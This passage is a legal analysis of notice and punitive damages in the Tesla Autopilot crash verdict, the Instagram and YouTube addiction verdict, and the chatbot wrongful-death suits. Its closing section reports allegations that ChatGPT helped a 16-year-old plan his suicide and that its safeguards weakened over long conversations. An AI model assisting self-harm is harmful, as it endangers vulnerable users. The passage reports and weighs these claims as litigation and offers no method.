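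Tesla has a good reply to Bloom's point about timing. Banner's estate asked for punitive damages after the two sides had exchanged evidence, and a claimant who cannot meet the lower standard for adding that claim cannot meet the higher one at trial. Bloom's distinction therefore depends on whether her jury had better evidence of what Tesla knew than Banner's estate did.

### Which crashes the jury could hear about

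Jurors who hear about many accidents may conclude that a product is dangerous without asking whether those accidents are relevant to the one before them. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, therefore lets a claimant use an earlier accident as evidence only if it is substantially similar, it is not too old, and its value as evidence outweighs the risk of prejudice or confusion.

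How similar an earlier crash must be depends on what it is supposed to prove, and the circumstances do not have to be identical. A crash in which a driver fell asleep, for example, can help show that Tesla knew its monitoring did not keep people alert, but it is much less useful for showing that the car should have recognised a parked Tahoe.

Bloom applied this rule the day before the trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025). She admitted evidence of Brown's crash, Banner's crash and one in Kanagawa, Japan. In Kanagawa, a Model X was following a slower vehicle that moved aside to avoid an obstruction. The Tesla then accelerated to its set speed and, the plaintiffs said, failed to detect a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and pedestrians.

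Tesla pointed out that none of the drivers in the earlier crashes had been pressing the accelerator, reaching for a dropped object or holding the wheel, and that none had hit a vehicle parked sideways off the road. Bloom thought jurors could consider these differences when deciding how much weight to give the crashes. All three drivers had been distracted despite Tesla's monitoring. One was watching a film, one was asleep, and nobody knew what had distracted the third. Pressing the accelerator mattered most to whether the car should have braked. It was less relevant to the plaintiffs' other complaints, that Autopilot made drivers less attentive, could be used on unsuitable roads and had not warned McGee of what was ahead.

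Software updates can change how a car behaves, which makes it harder to judge whether two crashes are similar. Bloom had ordered the plaintiffs to list any differences between McGee's Autopilot and the version in each of the other cars. They conceded that Brown's car had "slightly different software and hardware", but argued that both men had relied too much on Autopilot.

It makes sense to compare versions by the feature that the claimant says was defective. If an update enabled Autopilot to recognise trucks from the side, an earlier collision with a truck would be poor evidence about the newer version. But the update would not affect a complaint that Tesla monitored only the driver's hands. The pharmacy company could similarly argue that its forty reports concerned an old model, and the family would have to show that the new one still misread decimal points. That could be hard, because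 the company would hold most of the evidence about what had changed.

Tesla changed its monitoring after Brown's death. It introduced the rule that disables Autopilot after three strikes in August 2016, so his crash is of little use in judging how well that rule works. But McGee's 23 strikeouts are strong evidence that it did not work on him. Tesla can use the update to show that it took the problem seriously, but the plaintiffs can point to McGee's record as evidence that Tesla should have known the update was not enough.

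### What the jury heard about Tesla's knowledge

During the trial, Bloom admitted evidence of more crashes but excluded the NTSB's recommendations (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration*, 2025). Federal law bars the board's reports from lawsuits for damages because Congress wanted the board to write frankly about safety without worrying how lawyers would use its words. The plaintiffs argued that the ban covered only reports on the accident in dispute, but Bloom disagreed. The jury could therefore hear about Brown's crash, but not that the NTSB had then urged Tesla to restrict where Autopilot worked.

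Evidence of the additional crashes came from two sources. Tesla had admitted knowing of other collisions in which an inattentive driver was using Autosteer, eight according to its motion but 18 according to a summary of the court's order. Bloom also allowed 211 NHTSA crash reports into evidence, but only to show notice. She acknowledged that the plaintiffs had not shown the crashes in Tesla's admissions to be substantially similar, and she applied a more relaxed test to the NHTSA reports.

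According to Tesla, the judge told jurors that they could use the earlier incidents only as evidence of what Tesla knew about. Tesla says she also told them not to infer that a defect had caused any of the incidents, or that the circumstances were substantially similar to those of the crash at trial. If jurors followed that instruction, the earlier crashes proved little more than that Tesla knew people were crashing with Autopilot on, and the maker of any popular car knows that people crash in it.

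According to Tesla's own account of Autopilot's development, its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use the system on roads it was not meant for. Tesla cites this to show that it took misuse seriously, and says it studied drivers' behaviour and improved its warnings. But the account also shows that Tesla foresaw the kind of misuse that led to McGee's crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had not properly studied whether drivers complied with its instructions or how quickly they could react.

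Some of the dramatic evidence should have had little or no bearing on punitive damages. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding data from the crash, but Bloom found no bad faith and ruled the issue irrelevant to punishment. Jurors also heard Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praising Autopilot. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that Bloom criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking some of his statements out of context. Tesla's motion says she eventually agreed that its marketing was not relevant to punitive damages either.

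The jury could properly use only the evidence of how Tesla had developed Autopilot and responded to crashes, so the usable evidence was closer to the evidence in *Banner* than it had looked in June.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable, the first verdict against the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

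### A careless driver's share

The jurors put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. They valued the harm at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's death. Tesla had to pay its share, $42.57 million. Neither victim had been careless. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla, he would have been claiming for an accident that was mostly his own fault.

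A driver's carelessness can also defeat a claim if it is the only legal cause of the crash. This is a central part of Tesla's argument in its appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, No. 26-10858. McGee told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He accepted that he was responsible for driving safely and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. Drivers without Autopilot also run the same stop sign. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have been holding his phone if his car had lacked Autopilot.

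The plaintiffs reply that Autopilot encourages this kind of carelessness. McGee said he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Cummings thought McGee felt free to reach for his phone because he trusted the car to handle the driving. She also thought Tesla would probably have suspended him from Autopilot that day under the stricter rules it introduced in the 2023 recall.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, says courts have repeatedly rejected similar theories. In one case, a federal appeal court held that Apple was not liable for a crash that claimants blamed on a driver distracted by an iPhone. But Autopilot, unlike a phone, steers the car and takes over much of the work that keeps a driver's attention on the road, so a lapse of attention is one of the main risks its designers have to deal with. The French appeal court reasoned similarly about the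 pilots of Flight 447.

The plaintiffs' claim that a different design would have prevented this crash is weaker. McGee was holding the wheel and pressing the accelerator, and he could still have sped and dropped his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road. But the car had detected the Tahoe, so a timely warning might have made him look up. The jury's division of fault fits this evidence reasonably well.

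### Whether meeting industry standards is enough

Tesla's other main argument is that its car met or exceeded every industry standard in 2019. According to its motion, the plaintiffs' experts could not name a comparable car that restricted Autopilot-like features by location, monitored drivers with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. Tests of the most advanced cars of that year showed that none would have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. Florida law requires juries to judge a design by the technology available when the product was made.

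Following industry practice does not settle whether a company was negligent, as Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper*. It matters more for punitive damages, because those depend on the company's state of mind. A manufacturer that follows standards its regulator has endorsed can more easily argue that it honestly believed its product was safe enough. Florida's Supreme Court has overturned punitive awards partly for this reason, including the one against Chrysler.

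But that inference is weaker when a company knows something the standard doesn't account for. Under the Level 2 standard, the driver decides when and where to use the system. A company with evidence that many drivers decide badly has less reason to think the standard is enough. Tesla had one such piece of evidence, a survey it commissioned in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers (about 7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. That is a small minority, but still a lot of people on the road.

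The fact that no car had all three features also matters less than Tesla suggests, because the plaintiffs could win on design if a single reasonable change would have prevented the crash. Restricting Autopilot by location would have answered the complaint about unsuitable roads, with or without a camera.

Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), joined by insurers and a technology trade group, warns that the verdict punishes innovation, and argues that Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had sold the Model S without any driver assistance. The brief also argues that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make cars brake for nonexistent hazards and cause rear-end collisions.

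The point about false braking is valid, and Hand's test would count the resulting collisions as part of the burden of the precaution. The broader warning is less persuasive. Limiting where Autopilot works would have preserved its benefits on the highways it was designed for, and a company can avoid this kind of liability by adding such a limit without abandoning the feature.

The Washington Legal Foundation proposes that punitive damages should be unavailable in strict liability cases if a manufacturer complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce the danger, or was less to blame than somebody else. The second condition would protect almost any company that had issued a patch, however inadequate. The third wrongly treats a company's share of the harm as a measure of its state of mind, since Tesla's attitude to safety did not depend on how fast McGee was driving. The first has the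 most support in Florida's case law, most strongly in *Banner*. Federal judges applying Florida law must normally follow the state's appeal courts unless they have good reason to think that the Florida Supreme Court would disagree.

### Three times what?

If the Eleventh Circuit upholds some punitive damages, it will still have to decide how much Tesla owes. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant entitled thereto". The plaintiffs gave up any attempt to use an exception that allows a higher limit. The two sides disagree about whether to triple only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages or the full amount before the jury divided fault.

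| | Tesla's share | Full amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $42.57m | $129m |
| Three times that amount | $127.71m | $387m |
| The $200m award as a multiple | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Punitive damages Tesla would pay | $127.71m | $200m |
| Total Tesla would pay | $170.28m | $242.57m |

The choice is therefore worth about $72 million. Even the lower total is nearly three times the settlement that Tesla turned down.

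Tesla has the better reading of the text. The court's judgment awarded the plaintiffs $42.57 million from Tesla and described them as entitled to that sum. Using the full amount of the loss also produces odd results when a defendant is barely at fault. In Tesla's example, a company responsible for 1 percent of a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. The argument for using the full amount is that it measures the victims' harm, which is the same even if someone else was also to blame.

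Florida's Supreme Court came close to settling the issue in 2023, in *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco*. A jury had awarded $300,000 in compensation and $16 million in punitive damages, and had found the tobacco company half responsible. The court compared the punitive damages with the company's $150,000 share of the compensation and found them disproportionate. The Washington Legal Foundation says this effectively defeats the plaintiffs' argument, but Tesla accepts that the court did not expressly decide how the statutory limit works. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Bloom used the full $129 million when she considered whether the punitive award against Tesla was proportionate.

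Tesla also argues that the US Constitution sets a lower cap on punitive damages. The US Supreme Court has suggested that when compensation is already substantial, punitive damages may have to be no larger than the compensation. This would reduce them to $42.57 million and the total to about $85 million. Tesla also wants its share of the compensation cut to about $23 million, which would lower the cap on punitive damages under either rule.

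Tesla argues that $200 million is excessive by comparing it with the maximum federal penalty of $21,000 for a car that breaks safety rules. This comparison is selective because the same law allows up to $105 million for a related series of violations, as the Chamber acknowledges in its brief, and the plaintiffs' case was about a design that Tesla had sold to many people. The Constitution does not allow a jury to punish Tesla directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, so the award cannot include a penalty for the deaths of Brown and Banner. But the earlier crashes can help to show how blameworthy Tesla was in this case.

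## Instagram and YouTube: a negligence verdict built on internal research

A 20-year-old woman called Kaley, identified in court papers as K.G.M., sued Meta and Google's YouTube, saying she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her lawyers had no earlier crash to show what the companies knew, so they relied heavily on internal documents and research. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent and awarded her a total of $6 million.

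Kaley testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and was on social media "all day long". She said her addiction had worsened her mental health (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*). TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and lawyers on both sides treated hers as a test case.

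### Seven questions about each company

Jurors answered the same seven questions about each company in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), and they answered yes to all of them.

| | What jurors had to decide | Legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was the company negligent in designing or operating its platform? | Breach |
| 2 | Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | Causation |
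| 3 | Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was or was likely to be dangerous for minors using it in a foreseeable way? | Notice |
| 4 | Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this? | Notice |
| 5 | Did it fail to warn them adequately? | Failure to warn |
| 6 | Would a reasonable platform company have given a warning or safety instructions? | Standard of care |
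| 7 | Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | Causation |

The first two questions cover negligent design and the other five cover failure to warn. Some summaries of the case wrongly say the jury did not find negligent design. An appeals court could reject one claim and uphold the other, but it would then have to decide what to do about the damages, because the jury awarded a single amount for both.

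The third question combines actual and constructive notice, so a juror who thought Meta knew of the danger and a juror who thought it had carelessly failed to find out would both have answered yes. News reports generally say the jury found that the companies knew, but the answer to this question doesn't establish that.

The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours and sided with Kaley by ten votes to two. At least nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim.

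The jury put her loss at $3 million and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It also found, in the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. As in *Grimshaw*, malice can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety. The jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $0.9 million against YouTube, bringing the totals to $4.2 million and $1.8 million.

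This finding is better evidence of actual knowledge than the answer to the third question, because a company must know of a danger to consciously disregard it. But jurors did not have to say which of the three kinds of misconduct they found or which documents persuaded them.

### What Meta's staff wrote

TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that jurors saw executives' emails, presentations and studies by Meta's staff. Kaley's lawyers said afterwards that evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury, according to the ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). The lawyers had an interest in saying so, but the finding of malice suggests they were right.

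The most widely quoted messages come from a related federal lawsuit, and the Los Angeles jury may not have seen them. A senior researcher at Meta wrote "IG is a drug", and another employee replied "We're basically pushers", according to Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to*. The researcher also wrote "We are causing Reward Deficit Disorder", according to The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026). The exchange appeared in a 5,807-page filing with reports by four experts who had studied internal documents. The experts broadly concluded that the companies knew their platforms were addictive and still put engagement ahead of safety.

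The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, lists an internal report that described young users as "the best ones" for long-term retention. Another estimated that a 13-year-old was worth about $270 to the company over a lifetime.

Some of these documents are better proof of knowledge than others. The $270 estimate shows that Meta had a financial motive to attract teenagers, but most consumer businesses estimate what a customer is worth. The "drug" message may have been a joke or an exaggeration, though the person who wrote it had a job studying users. A study linking a particular feature to a particular harm would be much stronger evidence, because it would also point to a precaution, as the pharmacy company's forty reports did.

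A document can also prove that a company knew about a danger other than the one that harmed the plaintiff. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* describes an internal policy under which people could report an account 16 times for predatory behaviour before Meta banned it. The article treats the policy as an example of constructive knowledge, but the policy looks more like actual knowledge, since somebody had to decide how many reports to tolerate. It would be much stronger evidence for a child whom a predator had found through Instagram than for someone suing over an endless feed.

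Kaley also needed scientific evidence that the platforms could cause the harm she described, because Meta's researchers could have sincerely called Instagram addictive in internal messages and still been wrong.

### Disputed science and a difficult childhood

Experts don't agree on how to define social media addiction. Before the trial, the companies tried to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on whether social media can cause this kind of harm, accusing them of picking convenient studies and overstating what those studies showed.

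Judge Carolyn Kuhl explained in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) that a judge should exclude clearly unreliable expert opinions but leave genuine scientific disputes to the jury. She relied on a case about a railway worker who died of lymphoma, in which an appeal court let an expert blame diesel exhaust even though no study had established that exact link. Population studies find associations, and an expert has to judge whether they are causal. Kuhl contrasted this with a case about a diabetes drug, in which the expert relied on a single study whose authors warned that its result might be a false positive, and did not consider other human studies that found no link.

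She allowed Dr Kara Bagot, one of the plaintiffs' experts, to testify that features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, could cause the kinds of harm Kaley alleged. This approach allows a jury to hear a scientific theory that many researchers reject. The verdict means ten jurors found Kaley's case more likely than not to be true, and it should carry little weight in the scientific debate.

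Meta also argued that Kaley's problems came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. A spokesperson said the jury's only task was to decide whether her struggles "would have existed without Instagram", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History*.

The form asked a slightly different question, whether Instagram was a substantial factor in the harm. Kaley said social media had made her problems worse, so jurors could accept that she would have struggled anyway and still answer yes. Her childhood offers another explanation for her illness, but it may also have made her more vulnerable to a product designed to keep her watching.

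YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media. Its data showed that Kaley had spent an average of about one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. But Shorts launched in 2020, when she was about 14 and had been using YouTube for roughly eight years. The figure is also little help in judging the effect of autoplay, which she said had contributed to her addiction.

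Both companies pointed to tools that let people monitor and limit their use. Some came too late for Kaley. Meta (2026) says that in 2024, when she was about 18, it launched Teen Accounts, which apply protections automatically.

On the warning claim, the companies said that no warning would have changed Kaley's behaviour, and Meta said she had not read Instagram's terms of service. Her lawyers wanted large, prominent warnings instead. Kaley's mother testified that she learned of the dangers from a television programme long after her daughter had started using the apps, and that she would never have given Kaley a phone had she known. Hindsight may have shaped her testimony, but it gave the jury some evidence that a warning could have influenced a parent even if a child would have ignored it.

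### Separating the feed from the posts

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what other people post there. If Kaley had sued over particular posts, she would probably have lost before trial. Her lawyers instead sued over features that Meta and YouTube had built, such as autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts as the user moves down the page.

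Meta replied that infinite scroll had merely led her to watch content. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl held that a company could be liable for a feature that drove someone to keep watching, even if what she watched was also harmful. Section 230 does not protect a company just because the injury would not have happened without someone else's posts. Kuhl rejected the companies' free speech argument for a similar reason. She did not think an endless feed was like a publisher's choice of material, because the feed affects how people use the platform whatever they are viewing.

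Calvert (2026) explains in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* that the judge told jurors they could not hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for recommending it. Jurors could hold it liable only for harm from the platform's design or operation.

Critics think this distinction makes no sense. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026) gives the example of an Instagram that shows only videos of paint drying. It argues that nobody would become addicted, even if the feed were endless, so the harm must come from the content. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls the distinction "illusory" in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, and warns that plaintiffs will always sue over design if courts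 let them.

The paint example shows that a feed needs interesting content to do harm, but it doesn't rule out that the feed's design contributes. Instagram could have the same posts and a feed that stops after twenty. If children using that version slept more and felt less compelled to check their phones, the endless feed would be causing part of the harm.

The critics have a stronger point about some of Kaley's injuries. Her compensation covered anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. An endless feed is a plausible cause of compulsive use, but body dysmorphia seems to depend much more on which pictures she saw. Jurors awarded a single sum of $3 million, so it is unclear how much was for each injury. AI companies may have a weaker claim to this protection, since a chatbot writes its own answers.

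### Motions, appeals and a settlement with the states

Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta argued that Kaley's addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos, according to Hollingsworth LLP. Kuhl refused both requests on 9 June 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). She found substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*).

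She also upheld the punitive damages. In the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), Kaley's lawyers quote her as finding "willful and conscious disregard" by Meta for the safety of minors, and evidence that YouTube had put profit ahead of their safety.

Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Section 230 is likely to be a central issue.

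Other claimants may not be able to use the same theory. A California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, YouTube and other platforms, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

State governments brought a separate case against Meta that went to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. They alleged that Meta had designed harmful features, misled the public about their safety and broken children's privacy law. Their exhibits included a 2016 email that described Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *The young ones are the best ones*.

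The two sides announced a settlement eight days into the trial. Meta would pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, as the Alabama Attorney General (2026) lists them. For users under 18, Meta would also:

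- limit use to two hours a day and block it between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions
- turn off notifications at night and during school hours by default
- stop showing how many likes a post has
- offer a feed that is not personalised

The settlement still needed the court's approval when the states announced it. It ended the trial before any verdict, so the claim that Meta deceived the public remains an allegation. Families can still sue, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General*.

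If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This addresses the objection that teenagers might move to another app if Instagram acted alone. The terms may also affect later negligence cases, because once Instagram limits teenagers' use by default, its competitors will find it harder to argue that such limits are impractical.

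### The cost of finding out

Meta's researchers produced some of the best evidence against their employer. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in Los Angeles, said internal research teams once had relative freedom but no longer seemed to, TechDefused reports. Concern about this has grown since 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen leaked some of the company's findings. AI companies that study how their models behave face the same problem, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*.

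Without the research, Meta might have avoided punitive damages, which were half of what it owed. It could still have been liable for compensation based on constructive notice, which is harder to prove against a platform than against a shop with milk on the floor. A jury can easily judge how often a shop should check its aisles, but it would struggle to judge what a study of teenagers would have found, especially when the company holds most of the data.

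Internal research is less damaging to a company that acts on it, because fixing a problem soon after a study finds it is evidence of care. But a large company runs many studies, some of them weak, and can't act on every one. An opposing lawyer can pick out the most alarming studies, so managers still have a reason not to ask certain questions.

Sending sensitive findings through lawyers offers only limited protection. MLex (2026) reports that in the states' case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Meta had improperly redacted its lawyers' business advice, because only their legal advice could be redacted.

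With outside scrutiny, it would matter less if a company stopped studying its products' risks. Under the proposed settlement, an independent auditor would have extensive access to Meta's information and could report concerns directly to the attorneys general. But the auditor would check compliance with the settlement, so Meta would still decide which new risks its researchers study.

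## ChatGPT and Character.AI: users who harmed themselves

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October. In a petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company. Similar suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2025. They accuse the company of keeping its chatbot running despite knowing that it responded badly to people in crisis.

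### A chatbot's words as speech or product

Character Technologies asked the federal judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss Garcia's case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025 Conway let the negligence and product liability claims proceed. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had contributed to Sewell's death.

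The company argued that its chatbots produce speech, which users have a right to receive under the First Amendment. That argument has defeated similar claims about older media. In 1988, for example, a California appeal court threw out a suit that blamed a 19-year-old's suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's music, partly on free speech grounds.

The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that Conway ruled that the company could rely on its users' rights, but declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, leaving the question open. The comparison with music is weak in one respect, because a song is the same for every listener, while a chatbot replies to one person who may have just described a plan to hurt himself. The company can therefore foresee the harm much more easily than a record label can. But the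 reply may still be speech, since a telephone call is also addressed to one person and counts as speech.

Character Technologies also argued that it provided a service, which product liability law does not cover. Conway treated the app as a product because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features. Other courts have disagreed on whether online platforms are products. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Facebook's owner, reasoning that the site was more like a service, while a federal judge that year examined each feature of several social media platforms separately. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service". Plaintiffs who also plead negligence can pursue that claim whether or not the software counts as a product.

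Conway also kept Google and Character Technologies' two founders in the case. She found it enough that Garcia had alleged Google gave Character Technologies significant help and actually knew of the dangers, according to Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing Garcia. In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defence appeal early. In January 2026 the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

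### What the Raines say OpenAI knew

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC set out what they believe the company knew. OpenAI disputes the case, and no jury has tested these allegations.

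The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored each of Adam's messages for signs of danger and flagged 377 for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age. The Raines say that the software never ended a conversation or alerted his parents, and that it gave a risk score of zero to a photograph from his last day that showed he was in immediate danger.

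Software recorded these flags, as it did George McGee's 23 Autopilot strikeouts, but the records don't show that any employee read them, so they are better evidence of constructive notice than of actual notice. A jury could decide that a company that built software to detect suicidal users should also have arranged a response for when it detected one.

The Raines also rely on changes to OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. From 2022 the rules required it to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. Its guidance on mental health was to help users feel heard, suggest support and crisis services, and "not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on topics requiring extra care.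 The Raines allege that OpenAI made both changes to keep users engaged.

They probably overstate the old rule's strictness by describing it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. A teenager who says he is in despair is not obviously asking for content that promotes self-harm. The newer rules still told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm, and OpenAI can argue that ending the conversation would leave a suicidal person more alone. The transcripts are harder for OpenAI to defend, because ChatGPT allegedly broke even the newer rules by helping Adam plan his death and offering to draft a note to his parents.

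The family also alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests on GPT-4o to a week to launch it a day before a Google event. They infer from a later OpenAI document that the company tested the model mostly with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions in those tests, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several messages.

Single questions are a poor test of a product that people talk to for hours. In his last weeks, Adam sent more than 300 messages in a single day. If a safeguard works on 99 percent of messages and its failures are independent, it has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once over 300 messages.

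The real safeguards may do worse than that, because they become less reliable as a conversation grows. OpenAI acknowledged this in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, on the day the Raines sued. It also acknowledged that its software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the problem with long conversations "over time". The post proves that OpenAI knew about that problem by August 2025, but Adam had died in April. The Raines allege that OpenAI's internal data already showed a sharp rise in conversations about self-harm and other crises, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they do not yet have direct proof. They would need internal records to show when OpenAI learned of the pattern.

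### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and trusted people, according to Carrier Management (2025). It also said that he had described having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people ignored his requests for help.

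Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that OpenAI also accused Adam of breaking its terms of use by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures. Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* reports that the company also raised Section 230 and comparative fault as defenses. Comparative fault would reduce any damages by Adam's share of the blame.

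The 100 referrals are good evidence against recklessness, since a company that built them into its product was not indifferent to suicidal users, but they are weaker evidence against negligence. If ChatGPT suggested a crisis line and then went back to helping Adam plan his suicide, the referral shows that the software detected the danger and still failed to act on it. Jurors would need to see the messages before and after each referral. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family's first complaint quoted the chats selectively, and the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

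OpenAI's argument about its terms of use is less convincing. A manufacturer generally has to plan for misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking a parent. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is also hard to reconcile with instructions for it to stay in conversations with people who are thinking about suicide. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI has a stronger argument if Adam disguised his requests, because that would have made them harder to recognise. Even then, jurors might ask why a 16-year-old could get past the safeguards.

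### One judge for many cases

In November 2025 the plaintiffs in seven other ChatGPT cases asked California's courts to bring their cases and the Raines' before one judge. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026, by which time there were twelve cases. The proceeding is called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431.

Each family keeps its own claim in a coordinated proceeding, but a single judge handles the questions the cases share. These include whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its output is protected speech, and which internal documents OpenAI must hand over. This helps plaintiffs who want to prove a pattern, because records of how GPT-4o responded to users in crisis could be relevant to every case. Coordination can also delay the earliest case. Murphy's order paused all twelve cases, including further arguments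 over whether the complaints were legally adequate, until the courts assigned a trial judge.

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit over two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that the parallel state case might not resolve every claim, so his ruling is little guide to whether the claims are sound. At the start of December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* still described the families as finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

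By 4 September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to users or people around them (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). At least 37 of these came from a single school shooting in Canada, so the number of cases about self-harm is much smaller than the total. Four more people sued in October, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the coordinated proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One of the four cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Eight state attorneys general sued in the same week, mainly accusing OpenAI of making false claims about safety.

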